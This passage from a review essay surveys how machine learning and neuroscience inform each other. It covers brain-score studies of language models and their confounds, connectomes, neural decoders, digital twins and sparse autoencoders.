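Feghhi and Hadidi's group also asked how much of GPT2-XL's remaining success came from simple features. These were the position of a word or sentence, the number of words and, for the passages, GloVe's fixed word vectors. If GPT2-XL explains 4% of a voxel's variance, the simple features explain 3.5% and both together explain 4%, then GPT2-XL adds only 0.5 points, and the simple features account for 87.5% of what it explains.

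| Recordings | Noise ceiling | GPT2-XL's score in 2021, as a share of the ceiling | Share of GPT2-XL's fit that simple features account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of people reading passages | 0.32 | Close to 100% | Over 85% |
| Electrodes, people reading sentences | 0.17 | Close to 100% | Over 80% |
| Scans of people hearing stories | 0.20 | 32% | Nearly 100% |

A sentence's position in its passage and its word count alone accounted for essentially everything that the untrained GPT2-XL predicted. Feghhi's team explain how a random network can carry this information. The nonlinearity in its layers produces values that are positive on average, so adding up the values for each word gives a larger total for longer sentences. GPT-2 also adds a code for each word's place in the text, so sentences at the same point in different passages get similar values. The untrained network's success is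 therefore poor evidence that transformers are built like brains.

### How much of the result survives

Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the podcast study, reviewed a draft of Hadidi's paper. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed with its criticism of shuffled sentences but feared readers would take it as a verdict on the whole field. Most studies had not made this mistake. Caucheteux and King and Goldstein's team, for example, kept neighbouring recordings together. Nastase also called the three data sets odd and small, and pointed out that the link between next-word prediction and brain score appears in larger ones.

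Hadidi and colleagues largely accept this in the published version. They checked 28 studies that used other recordings and found shuffled splits in only one. They restrict their conclusions to the three data sets, describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive, and acknowledge that small samples put large models at a disadvantage. Schrimpf has not dropped the claim, and in a September 2025 talk again presented the 2021 result that the better a model predicts the next word, the more it resembles the brain.

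Word position can also be more than a confound. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises from word to word as a reader builds up the meaning of a sentence. Both a feature that counts words and a model that represents meaning will predict this rise. The rise may well reflect language processing, but these recordings can't show which of the two is closer to what the brain is doing.

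Others have looked for confounds and found that the match holds. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports that it holds under new measures of similarity and with fewer features, and that it is specific to models trained on human language. The larger data sets provide good evidence that language models predict activity in the language areas, but better data splits don't explain why they do.

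### Useful features without prediction

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, scanned five people who each listened to about five hours of podcasts, and tested 97 sets of features taken from language models, translation programs and other language software. Feature sets that were better for predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.85. They argue that this correlation does not show that the brain itself works by predicting upcoming words.

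But features that were good for other things also predicted brain scans well. The correlation with brain prediction was 0.86 for how well a set of features could reproduce the other 96 sets, a measure of how general its information is. It was 0.78 for how well the features could reproduce those inside an English-to-German translation program. By the reasoning used for next-word prediction, the brain's language areas would be translating English into German, although none of the five volunteers spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth propose that guessing words makes a model discover features of language that are useful for almost everything, including predicting brain scans.

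They also compared layers within GPT-2 Small, where the last of the 12 layers is the best for predicting the next word. If some part of the brain represented upcoming words, the last layer should explain activity there that the ninth layer does not. But the last layer explained nothing significant beyond the ninth anywhere in the cortex, while the ninth explained activity that the last one missed.

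Antonello and Huth acknowledge that this test has limits. Scanners may be too slow and coarse to pick up predictions of single words, and the brain might also predict ideas further ahead. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, found support for this second possibility in scans of 304 people listening to stories. Adding information about words further ahead improved a language model's fit to their brain activity. But any features that describe the coming words also describe the topic, the grammar and the words already spoken, so a better fit doesn't show that the listener's brain predicted the coming words.

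The same difficulty affects the signals that Goldstein's team found before each word. A listener who has just heard "salt and" may still be processing "salt" when "pepper" begins. GloVe gives the two words similar numbers, so a linear map can use those for "pepper" to predict activity that "salt" caused. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that such dependencies between words can explain both the early signals and why they vary with a word's predictability. Antonello's (2026) commentary on their work, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, also points to the statistical structure of language as a possible source of the early signals.

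Goldstein's team had anticipated part of this objection. They removed the information that each word shared with the one before it, and the early signal remained. However, words also depend on others much further back. The match between early activity and GPT-2's wrong guesses is harder to dismiss, but GPT-2 computes its guesses from the preceding words, so they also carry information about what the listener has already heard. People clearly can predict words, and unexpected words produce larger responses, but the recordings don't yet show that the brain forms a specific guess before each word, or that it learned language by doing so.

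### Larger models, other languages and timing

Language models that predict words more accurately are not always better models of the brain. Among the networks Caucheteux and King tested, those that guessed 32% of words correctly best matched the fMRI scans and those that guessed 43% best matched MEG, while the most accurate, at 46%, did significantly worse. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) reports a similar pattern in larger models, where the link between next-word prediction and brain score fades once a model surpasses human proficiency in language. Image-recognition networks likewise stopped improving as models of the visual cortex once they became very accurate.

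*From Language to Cognition* proposes that better prediction stops improving a model's match to the brain's language areas because those areas mainly handle the form of language. A model that has mastered form can keep improving its predictions by using world knowledge and reasoning, which in people depend largely on other parts of the brain.

The effect of size alone is less clear. One study Nastase lists reported that models with billions of weights match brain recordings better than models with millions. But larger models usually also have longer embeddings, which give the linear map more numbers to fit with. *From Language to Cognition* controlled for the number of features and found that size no longer reliably predicted the match. It also found that models still have room to improve on current benchmarks, whereas the scores in 2021 were near-perfect.

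The match extends beyond English. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. In all three languages, transformers predicted activity across the language areas and well beyond them. If word prediction explained the match, the layers that fit the brain best should be those whose features follow surprisal. But surprisal did not reproduce the pattern across layers, and neither did a measure of how far each layer compresses its information. The study suggests the match may mostly reflect word meanings, which models and brains both have to represent.

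Electrode recordings have given more support to the idea that language models and the brain process language in a similar sequence. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* compared the layers of GPT2-XL and Llama 2 with activity in Broca's area, a language area in the frontal lobe. Later layers best matched later activity. An fMRI scanner could not have detected this order, because the sequence ends before blood flow changes. The result suggests that Broca's area transforms each word in steps, though many systems that gradually combine a word with its context might show the same order.

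Researchers have also studied where language models predict brain activity poorly. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* used a language model to propose what the poorly predicted passages had in common. The two main themes were social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on material about these themes improved its match with the brain. The texts were all stories, so the study may have missed other gaps.

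### Whether models learn language as people do

Language models train on as many as trillions of words, thousands of times more than a child hears, which is one objection to treating them as learners like us. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2-style models on about 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, and found that these models predicted the passage scans nearly as well as fully trained ones. But the study used shuffled sentences, and Hadidi and colleagues point out that under those conditions their label model, which has read no text, does about as well as the full GPT2-XL. The result therefore can't show that the models learn from as few words as children do.

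A related dispute is over whether children could learn grammar from experience or must be born with much of it. *Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 review, describes how computational work has challenged the older view that core language abilities are innate, by showing that systems can learn abilities once thought impossible to learn. Language models support part of this argument. Nobody programs grammar into them, so they show that enough text contains the information needed to learn a grammar. Children learn from far fewer words, while acting in the world and talking to people who respond, and a brain score doesn't show whether children and models learn grammar in the same way.

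### What neuroscientists have learned

Neuroscientists knew before 2020 that the brain responds more strongly to unexpected words, and n-gram models had already linked that response to probability. Language models added a way to measure context in ordinary speech and stories. Even in the strict reanalysis by Hadidi's group, every model that uses context predicted brain activity better than the fixed word lists, though often only slightly.

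Caucheteux and King also traced when context matters. Visual features of a word best predicted activity in the visual cortex about 100 milliseconds after the word appeared. Word features outperformed visual ones by the most at about 400 milliseconds, and features that combine a word with its context outperformed word features by the most at about one second, across many areas on both sides of the brain. Building this timeline with sentences written specially for each contrast would have taken a great deal of work.

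The most convincing use of a model so far is an experiment in which Greta Tuckute and colleagues used GPT2-XL to control responses in the language areas. They fitted the model to scans of people reading varied sentences, then searched a large collection of text for sentences that the model predicted would produce very strong or very weak responses. The chosen sentences had the predicted effects in new volunteers. Like the images that Bashivan's team designed for monkeys' V4, these sentences went beyond the ordinary material used for fitting. The experiment also showed that the language areas respond most to sentences that are somewhat surprising and unusual in form, and less to very ordinary sentences and to strings of words that hardly make sense.

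Some researchers now want to change the models as well as the sentences. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (June 2026) proposes treating language models somewhat as biologists treat mice or fruit flies. It describes "brain-tuning", in which researchers retrain a model on brain recordings from people doing a natural task. Experimenters could then remove one ability from a model, or change its training data, and check whether its match with the brain changes as a theory predicts. They can't do this to people, and there is no animal to try it in.

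## Machine learning as an instrument for studying the brain

Treating a language model as a model organism makes sense only if it resembles a brain closely enough for its failures to be informative. Neuroscientists also use machine learning in ways that don't require this resemblance. A program that traces nerve fibres through microscope images only needs to be accurate, and its users can usually check its accuracy against careful tracing by people.

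### Tracing neurons through microscope images

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue". Neuroscientists had to wait decades for one because the thinnest nerve fibres are visible only under an electron microscope, which looks at very thin slices, and someone then has to follow each fibre from slice to slice. Biologists did this by hand for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and finished in 1986 after more than a decade.

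Convolutional networks now do most of the tracing. For each pair of neighbouring points in the stack of images, a network estimates how likely it is that both belong to the same cell. A second program joins fragments when the estimates along their shared border have a high average. For example, it would join two fragments with border estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, which average 0.88, but not two with estimates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.23. Other networks find the synapses. People then proofread the result, separating wrongly merged cells and reattaching lost branches.

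Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, used this method to produce a connectome, a map of neurons and their connections, for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. It has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Proofreading took about 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. When the team proofread 826 neurons again, the first version scored 99.2% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrongly included volume. This test compares proofreading with more proofreading, but earlier comparisons with light-microscope images of the same types of neuron had also found good agreement.

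The map is less complete for synapses than for neurons. The brain has around 130 million synapses, and the map joins only about 42% of them to a known neuron on both sides, mostly because the tracing left thin twigs at the receiving end detached from their neurons. The program also marks some synapses that don't exist. To remove the resulting false connections, Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five mapped synapses, but this rule also discards many weak connections that are real. If each synapse has an independent 42% chance of appearing on the map, a connection with 20 synapses passes the threshold about 97% of the time and one with six only about 5% of the time.

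Even so, researchers can now ask questions that require a map of the whole brain. The fly connectome has more than 8,400 cell types. Half of the neurons in the fly's visual lobes receive five or more synapses from neurons that project back from the central brain, so later stages influence much of early vision. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* uses the connectome to predict what some visual neurons detect before anyone has recorded from them.

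Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to what Crick thought impossible. They recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched films, then cut the same block of cortex, a little under a cubic millimetre, into nearly 28,000 slices. Five electron microscopes took six months to image the slices, producing two petabytes of data. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million detected synapses.

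The team tested synapse detection against 8,611 synapses that people had marked. The program found 89% of the marked synapses (recall), and 96% of its detections were real (precision). At those rates, about 503 million detections are correct and the program missed about 62 million synapses. Proofreading axons is the main bottleneck. Each axon takes between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so a long axon can take two weeks. The published data include 1,433 neurons with proofread axons, out of about 84,000 that the team has separated from their neighbours. Programs have begun to do some of the proofreading, and one made more than 164,000 corrections.

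*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* uses activity and wiring data from the same neurons to test an old idea that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. The idea held across layers of the cortex and across visual areas. To measure similarity, the researchers trained a recurrent network to predict each neuron's response to any film, then compared the simulated neurons. The conclusion therefore depends on two machine learning instruments, one for the wiring and one for the activity.

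The review *Connectomes* explains what a modeller must add to a wiring diagram to run it as a simulation. The images used to make the diagram don't directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits, so the modeller infers this from the transmitter that a program predicts for each neuron. The images don't show how strong a connection is either, so the modeller assumes that strength depends on the number of synapses. The fly wiring diagram also leaves out electrical synapses and the effects of chemicals such as dopamine.

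Simple simulations have still been useful. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly brain with neurons that add up their inputs, leak charge and fire at a threshold. They switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons and correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. In the same year Janne Lappalainen and colleagues filled in the missing connection strengths by giving an artificial network the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and training it to detect motion. The network's responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

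### Tracking behaviour and sorting spikes

A neuroscientist who records from an animal's brain also needs to know what the animal was doing. For decades researchers scored videos by hand or attached markers to the body. DeepLabCut, which Alexander Mathis, Mackenzie Mathis, Matthias Bethge and colleagues published in 2018, tracks body parts in ordinary video. A researcher marks the parts, such as the snout and paws, in about 200 frames, and the program gives their coordinates in the remaining frames about as accurately as a person would. It needs so few examples because its network was first trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs.

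Tracking animals' behaviour has shown that some neural activity once treated as noise is related to movement. In 2019, Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded around 10,000 neurons at a time in the mouse visual cortex and filmed the animals' faces. Whisking and other small facial movements predicted a substantial part of the activity that seemed to have no cause, even in complete darkness. Researchers had often averaged this activity away. Mathis (2025) reviews models that now link such behaviour to neural recordings. Some predict behaviour from neural activity, others reconstruct the activity, and others compress it into a few variables without reconstructing it.

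Spike sorting turns a recording into a separate list of spike times for each neuron. A thin probe in the brain measures voltage at hundreds of sites, and each site picks up spikes from several nearby neurons. Suppose a spike from neuron A measures 100 microvolts at the first site and 40 at the second, and a spike from neuron B measures 40 and 100. A reading of 100 and 40 means that A fired. A reading of 140 at both sites means that both fired at once, but a program that looks only for single spikes might mistake it for a spike from a third neuron.

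Kilosort, a widely used program from Pachitariu and colleagues, learns these patterns from the recording and subtracts them one by one. It also has to correct for movement, because the brain shifts slightly against the probe, which changes each neuron's pattern. Nobody knows the true spike times in most recordings, so developers test their programs largely on simulated data. Errors affect any later analysis. If a program splits one neuron into two, the two will seem to have very similar responses, and if it merges two neurons, the result may seem to respond to a wider range of things than either one does.

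### Decoding speech and movement

Most of the models in the earlier comparisons with the brain start from a picture or a sentence and predict brain activity. A decoder works in the opposite direction, starting from brain activity. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues decoded the handwriting that a man with a paralysed hand was attempting. Electrodes recorded activity in his motor cortex, and a recurrent network used it to estimate which letter he was trying to write. He produced 90 characters a minute, about 94% of them correct before any spelling correction.

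Speech decoders also use a language model. In 2023 Willett's team worked with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons that control muscles. As she tried to speak, a recurrent network turned her neural activity into probabilities for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The decoder combined these with a language model's probabilities to choose the most likely words. Suppose the network's output gives "pat" a probability of 0.5 and "bat" 0.4, and the preceding words are "he swung the". If the language model gives "pat" a probability of 0.001 and "bat" 0.2, multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.0005 for "pat" and 0.08 for "bat", so the decoder chooses "bat".

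The woman reached 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The decoder got 23.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and 9.1% wrong with a vocabulary of 50. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported about 97.5% accuracy with the larger vocabulary, in a man with ALS who used his implant for more than eight months. Some of that accuracy comes from the language model's knowledge of English, so it doesn't measure how much the electrodes can detect.

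Neuroscientists have also learned about the cortex from these devices, which exist to help patients. Willett's team found that signals for the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box overlap within a small area, so a few tiny electrode arrays are enough to record them. The team also found that the detailed pattern for each phoneme persists years after a person loses clear speech. Researchers could not have learned this from animals, and they needed no theory of language to find it with a decoder.

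### Models that stand in for an animal

A foundation model of neural activity is a large network trained on recordings from many animals or people, which researchers can adapt to new individuals. *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from features that experts design by hand to models that learn directly from raw recordings. Researchers often call such a model a digital twin when it is accurate enough to run simulated experiments on.

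Andreas Tolias and colleagues built a well-known model of the mouse visual cortex. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes how they trained it on activity recorded while mice watched action films. The model takes a video, along with measurements of the mouse's eyes and running, and predicts the activity of each neuron. All the mice share one large core network, and each neuron has its own small set of weights that reads from the core. For a new mouse, the researchers keep the core fixed and fit only these weights. The Debrief reports that as little as four minutes of new recording can be enough, and that the model predicted neural activity 25 to 46% better than earlier leading models.

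*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a model that learned only from natural videos but also predicted neurons' responses to artificial ones, such as moving dots. The team then built a version for the mouse whose cortex Bae and colleagues had mapped. Although the training included no anatomical data, researchers could use the model's weights for a neuron to tell fairly well which visual area the neuron was in, and to distinguish up to 11 types of excitatory cell.

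A digital twin allows experiments that would take too long in a live animal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* screened more than a million images for each simulated neuron, which would take nearly 12 days without a break in a live animal at one image a second. The researchers also designed images to make each neuron respond as strongly or as weakly as possible. They kept only neurons that the twin predicted well, and checked the results on separately built models. The study still lists its reliance on predicted responses as its first limitation, because two models trained on the same recordings can share a mistake.

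Digital twins of the human brain are cruder because they predict scans. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model that predicts activity across the cortex from video, sound and text, as a way to test theories "without requiring human subjects". According to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, the data cover 720 people and more than 1,000 hours, and simulated versions of classic experiments locate the expected brain areas. The model's predictions correlate at about 0.4 with the cleanest recordings, so they explain about 16% of the variance, although part of the remainder is noise.

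The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford plans to record about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years, using a high-resolution scanner and magnetoencephalography. That is about 140 hours per person, compared with about an hour and a half for TRIBE v2.

Brain scans are easier to predict when the model can use the scan from a few seconds earlier, because blood flow changes slowly. *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (Xu, 2026) compared simple and complex models on three sets of scans from people watching films. Using recent brain activity improved the predictions substantially, and a linear model that did so competed strongly with the complex models. In simulations, slowing the blood response without changing neural activity kept predictions accurate for longer. Researchers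 should therefore check that a complex model outperforms a linear one given the same information before concluding that it has learned how the brain works.

### Language models that read and run studies

Scientists now also use language models to read papers and run analyses. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues tested such models' knowledge of neuroscience with a set of questions called BrainBench. Each question paired the summary of a real neuroscience study with a copy in which only the result was changed. A model's answer was the version to which it assigned the higher probability.

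The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts and 50% for guessing. Experts who rated themselves in the top fifth for knowledge of the topic reached about 66%. Extra training on neuroscience papers raised one model's score by about three points. The models did much worse when they had only the sentence with the result, so they were also using the background and methods. A check for memorised text found little sign that the models had already seen the answers.

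The models dated from 2023 or earlier, so their margin over experts may now be larger. But choosing between two finished results is much easier than deciding which experiment is worth doing. Luo and colleagues also suggested that a high score might mean many published results are unsurprising given the earlier literature.

AI agents go further, because they plan and run a series of steps. In November 2025 the company Edison Scientific introduced Kosmos, which takes a question and a data set, then writes code and reads papers for up to 12 hours. Independent scientists who checked its reports judged about 79% of the statements accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements based on data analysis, but only 58% for interpretations of the findings. Given measurements from the connectomes of several species, Kosmos found a mathematical pattern in neurons' sizes and numbers of connections that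 researchers had already reported separately. This shows that it can find a real pattern in such data, but not that it would have identified the pattern as interesting without people to ask the question.

How much agents can do will also depend on how standardised the data are. An essay in The Transmitter's series *AI in neuroscience* argues that the first foundation models of the brain exist because some areas of neuroscience had already agreed on common data formats. An agent can analyse a hundred recordings quickly if they share a format, but not if each laboratory labelled its animals and brain areas in its own way.

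### Prediction without understanding

The connectomes and decoders do not depend on anyone understanding the networks that produced them, but using a network to explain the brain does. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald (2026), "You can't explain one black box with another black box."

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed this worry in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (The Transmitter, April 2026). He argues that a good theory compresses many observations into something small enough for a person to run in their head. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the spike with four variables, in equations that both predicted its shape and explained it. AI models don't need to be small, so they can predict without compressing the observations into a form a person could use. Zador writes that "we now need scientific models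 of our scientific models," and neuroscientists have begun training sparse autoencoders to find readable features inside their AI models.

He admits that the public may not mind if nobody can explain a model. The United States spends about 250 times as much on its two main science agencies as on its arts agency, and he doubts that this is because taxpayers find understanding beautiful. If a model leads to a treatment for seizures, few patients will ask whether anyone can explain it. He therefore argues that understanding matters because prediction without it may fail when a problem changes.

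His main evidence is an experiment on planets by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws, and it predicted later positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force. The forces it gave made no physical sense, and the law they implied changed with the sample of data. A model can predict the rest of an orbit from its shape and timing, so the first stage of training did not require it to represent force. A transformer that predicts neurons in the motor cortex could similarly succeed without representing what the circuit computes.

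That is an argument by analogy, but Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin had already found the problem in models of neural activity. In 2020 they tested flexible models on artificial data they had generated themselves, so they knew what process had produced the data. Some of the models that best predicted new data were the furthest from that process and had features it lacked, as Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* describes.

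The issue matters for a long argument over how neurons produce decisions. Averaged over many trials, the firing of some neurons climbs steadily before an animal chooses, as if they were adding up evidence. Suppose, though, that a neuron jumps from 10 to 50 spikes a second on each of four trials, after 100 milliseconds on the first, 200 on the second, 300 on the third and 400 on the fourth. The average rises to 20, then 30, then 40, then 50, even though the neuron's firing did not climb steadily on any trial. In 2015 a study in *Science* reported that jumps fitted the data better than steady climbs, and the argument has continued since.

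Engel and Genkin's remedy was to fit models to separate samples of the data and keep the features that appeared in all of them, rather than choose the model that predicted best. This works because the real process is the same in every sample while the noise differs, and it recovered the right answer for the artificial data. In 2025 they and their colleagues reported that, when they applied the method to recordings from monkeys' premotor cortex, neurons with very different firing patterns followed one shared decision variable. Their result is a good answer to the worry about black boxes, since a flexible model led to a simple description, though only after they changed how they selected it.

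Mazviita Chirimuuta argued that computational neuroscience faces a trade-off between accurate predictions and models that give understanding. Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that she confuses understanding a model with understanding the thing it models. In their example, a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model uses all five with different weights, but she can't keep the whole model in her head and always leaves out the fifth factor.

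If every factor in their example is 10 and the weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the behaviour is 27. Alice, who leaves out the last factor, gets 26, and Bob gets 20. Alice only partly understands her model, but she understands the behaviour better than Bob does.

The example assumes that the parts of Alice's model correspond to the real factors, which Engel's results put in doubt. If her five predictors gave accurate totals but were unrelated to the real factors, partly understanding them would teach her nothing about the behaviour's causes. Crook and Kästner accept that whether complex models deepen understanding is an empirical question. Their argument is stronger for the parts of a network that researchers choose themselves. They discuss a study in which Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to hold items in memory, some with synapses that change briefly after use and some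 without. The networks with changing synapses were more robust to losing connections and behaved more like the monkey prefrontal cortex. Researchers can learn from that comparison without decoding the trained weights.

Defenders of large models also expect them to capture something real about the brain. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that many neurons tend to act together in a few patterns, which are similar in different animals doing the same task. A model trained on many animals can learn these shared patterns, which would explain why it adapts so quickly to a new animal. The essay also says that the models might remain too complicated to explain. Another problem is that they have no body, whereas the effect of a motor command depends on the state of the muscles and on what the animal is attending to.

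Others think neuroscientists should stop expecting simple explanations. The Transmitter's *Accepting "the bitter lesson" and embracing the brain's complexity* takes its title from Richard Sutton's claim that general methods with more computing power eventually beat human insight, and argues for training large models on vast amounts of neural data. Eva Dyer, whose group has trained such models on recordings from many monkeys, gave a talk on the subject, *Embracing Complexity*, in December 2025. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, looks back at predictions from 2014 and finds that neuroscience driven by new tools has produced results, although turning them into treatments remains hard.

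In November 2026 Mineault and Bing Brunton debated whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that these models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. More data will probably improve the predictions, but it won't necessarily solve the problem that Engel found, because a larger model can fit the same recordings in more ways.

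Harder tests can narrow the choice of model. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) compares leading vision models that seemed equally good at predicting how neurons in monkeys respond. Researchers used each model to design images meant to set a neuron's firing to a chosen level, then showed the images to the animals and found that the models differed.

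Researchers can also use a model to find a hypothesis, then test it without the model. Lowet, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A hippocampal digital Twin reveals latent structure in freely flying bats*, trained a transformer to predict both the flight paths of bats and the activity of neurons in the hippocampus. The model represented different routes between the same two places similarly, although the routes were far apart in space. The team then found in the original recordings that the neurons fired in the same order at matching stages of the different routes. The pattern therefore exists in the bats' neurons, whether or not the transformer works like a hippocampus.

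## Neuroscience methods applied to artificial networks

Engineers can read every weight in a trained transformer, but the weights came from training, and nobody knows in detail what they do together. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares this to the neuroscientist's problem of explaining how firing neurons produce thoughts and decisions.

Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. A neuroscientist can record only a small fraction of an animal's neurons, and the animal is never in exactly the same state twice. A researcher with a language model can record every unit, switch any of them off, and run the same sentence again with nothing else changed. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues argued for using this access to study individual neurons and weights, an approach "inspired by neuroscience or cellular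 biology". Researchers now call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability.

### Sparse coding in the visual cortex

One of the field's main tools began as a theory of the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in V1. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had argued that the senses should encode the world efficiently, with little repetition between neurons. In 1996 two psychologists at Cornell University, Bruno Olshausen and David Field, proposed a specific form of this idea. They suspected that any natural image can be built from a few elements out of a large set, so an efficient code would keep most neurons quiet at any moment. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a program to minimise

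cost = the sum over pixels of (image − reconstruction)² + λ × the sum over elements of S(activity)

The reconstruction is a sum of the elements, each a small pattern of light and dark, weighted by their activities. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, and the function S makes the penalty larger when the same amount of activity is spread over many elements than when it is concentrated in a few. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

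The program had 192 elements, which started as random patterns. It was trained on about 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. For each patch it first found the activities that minimized an objective function, and from time to time it adjusted the elements to lower the function's average value. Nearly all of the elements became short edges or stripes, each in one place, at one angle and at one scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. An older method, which finds the patterns that explain the most variation among images, had produced elements that mostly did not resemble any known cell.

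Nothing in the cost function refers to edges, so the result doesn't have the weakness of the grid-cell networks, whose training target already contained the grid. Three different choices of S gave similar elements. Olshausen and Field also ran the program on artificial images built from known elements, and it recovered those elements. The match with the brain was only approximate, since the learned elements were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for real simple cells. The theory also didn't explain complex cells or sensitivity to the direction of movement. Later modellers objected that the learning rule requires each synapse to have information about the receptive fields of distant neurons, much the same objection biologists raise against backpropagation.

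### Sparse autoencoders

Olshausen and Field's follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), considered codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. This case matters most for language models, because a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons. Many neurons in language models seemed to respond to unrelated things, and researchers called these neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, in which the network represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns share neurons.

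Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. Cats activate the neurons in the pattern (1, 0), cars in the pattern (0, 1) and contracts in the pattern (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both cats and contracts, so it looks incoherent by itself. If the activations are (3, 4), they could come from cats at a strength of 3 and cars at 4, or from contracts alone at 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Both explanations fit exactly, but with a penalty of 0.1 per unit of strength, the total penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the sparse method selects contracts. This would be wrong if the text were about cats and cars, but the method relies on few concepts being present at once.

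The penalty also distorts the answer slightly. The total is lowest with contracts at 4.95 instead of 5, which adds an error of 0.05² = 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

A sparse autoencoder uses this kind of objective on a network's activity. The 1996 program had to adjust the activities for each image repeatedly until they settled. The autoencoder calculates them in one step, with a layer of ordinary artificial units, which makes it practical to run on billions of readings. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a small one-layer transformer. It turned the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who scored features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features much easier to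 interpret.

In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to millions of features in Claude Sonnet, then its middle-sized model. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* describes how these features respond to the same concept in different languages and in both text and pictures. Anthropic briefly released a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned far up, and it steered conversations towards the bridge.

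Anthropic's dictionary learning method draws on neuroscience, and the link is well documented but indirect. Anthropic described the method as building on earlier work in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics, and its name comes from signal processing. Anthropic borrowed a technique for analysing data, which would work just as well if the primary visual cortex (V1) did not use a sparse code.

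Readable features may still reveal little about what a network has learned. Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the usual summary scores often can't show whether the features come from learned computation. Untrained networks also did suspiciously well at predicting the brain scans of people who were reading.

### A chip whose workings are known

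Neuroscientists can rarely check their methods against a known answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tested such methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors well enough to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording treated the wiring as a connectome and the start of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours.

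First they removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and for some of these transistors it stopped only one game. Each of those does a small part of a general job, such as adding two digits, that only that game happened to need at that moment, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might.

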